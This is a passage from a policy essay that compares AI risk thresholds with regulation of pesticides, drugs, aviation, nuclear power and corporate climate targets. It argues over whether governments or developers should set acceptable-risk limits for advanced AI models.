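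Food regulators set limits such as the maximum pesticide residue on a crop, and every business of the same type has to meet the same rules. Private firms often carry out audits and certification. Drug manufacturers, too, can't be the only judges of whether their products are safe. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation, the US regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

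Corporate climate targets are unusual because a private body, the SBTi, sets the minimum for each company, and companies can choose whether to join. A system for AI commitments modelled on the SBTi would therefore be weaker than the rules for a pesticide, even if it started from a public limit.

Some of these regulators had an easier job, because a food inspector can measure pesticide residue. Nuclear regulation is a closer comparison to AI, since a core-damage estimate also depends on a risk model. Britain's approach may be the most useful for AI because it lets a regulator reject a weak argument even when the numbers are poor. However, the regulator would need enough experts and access to judge the argument, and it would have to publish its reasons for outsiders to learn where it had set the limit.

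### Should governments choose a limit while the science is young?

There are good reasons to leave thresholds to developers for now. They know their models best, and few legislatures could revise rules as often as Anthropic did in 2026. The International AI Safety Report warns that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, although waiting for conclusive evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. Experts at the Paris summit also warned against groupthink. A single official list of dangers could draw attention away from risks it omits.

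The case for public limits is that people who have never used an AI model could die in an attack that one makes possible, yet they have no say in a developer's policy. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that private companies must not decide alone what is safe enough. It calls for governments, academics and civil society to help choose the thresholds as well as check them. It also notes that leading developers provide nearly all the funding for cross-industry initiatives, which makes it hard to call those initiatives independent.

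A public limit would also help careful developers. As Anterola and colleagues argue, a minimum that applied to everyone would reduce the pressure to match a rival's weaker thresholds, at least in the countries that enforced it.

The arguments for waiting mostly concern tests and safeguards, which do need frequent revision. They are weaker reasons to let developers choose how much risk other people should accept. A government could set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people or more, and let each developer propose how to show that it complies. Governments adopted the 1.5°C goal even though scientists were still revising the carbon budget that went with it.

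Such a limit might be much stricter than it looks. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of 100 and the developer has to prove its case, the best estimate has to be 1 in a million or lower. That could stop the release of many advanced models, and a government that wanted those models, or feared falling behind another country, would be tempted to loosen the limit or accept weaker proof. Public limits can also be too lax, but a government that loosened one by law would have to do so openly, and the people exposed to the risk could object.
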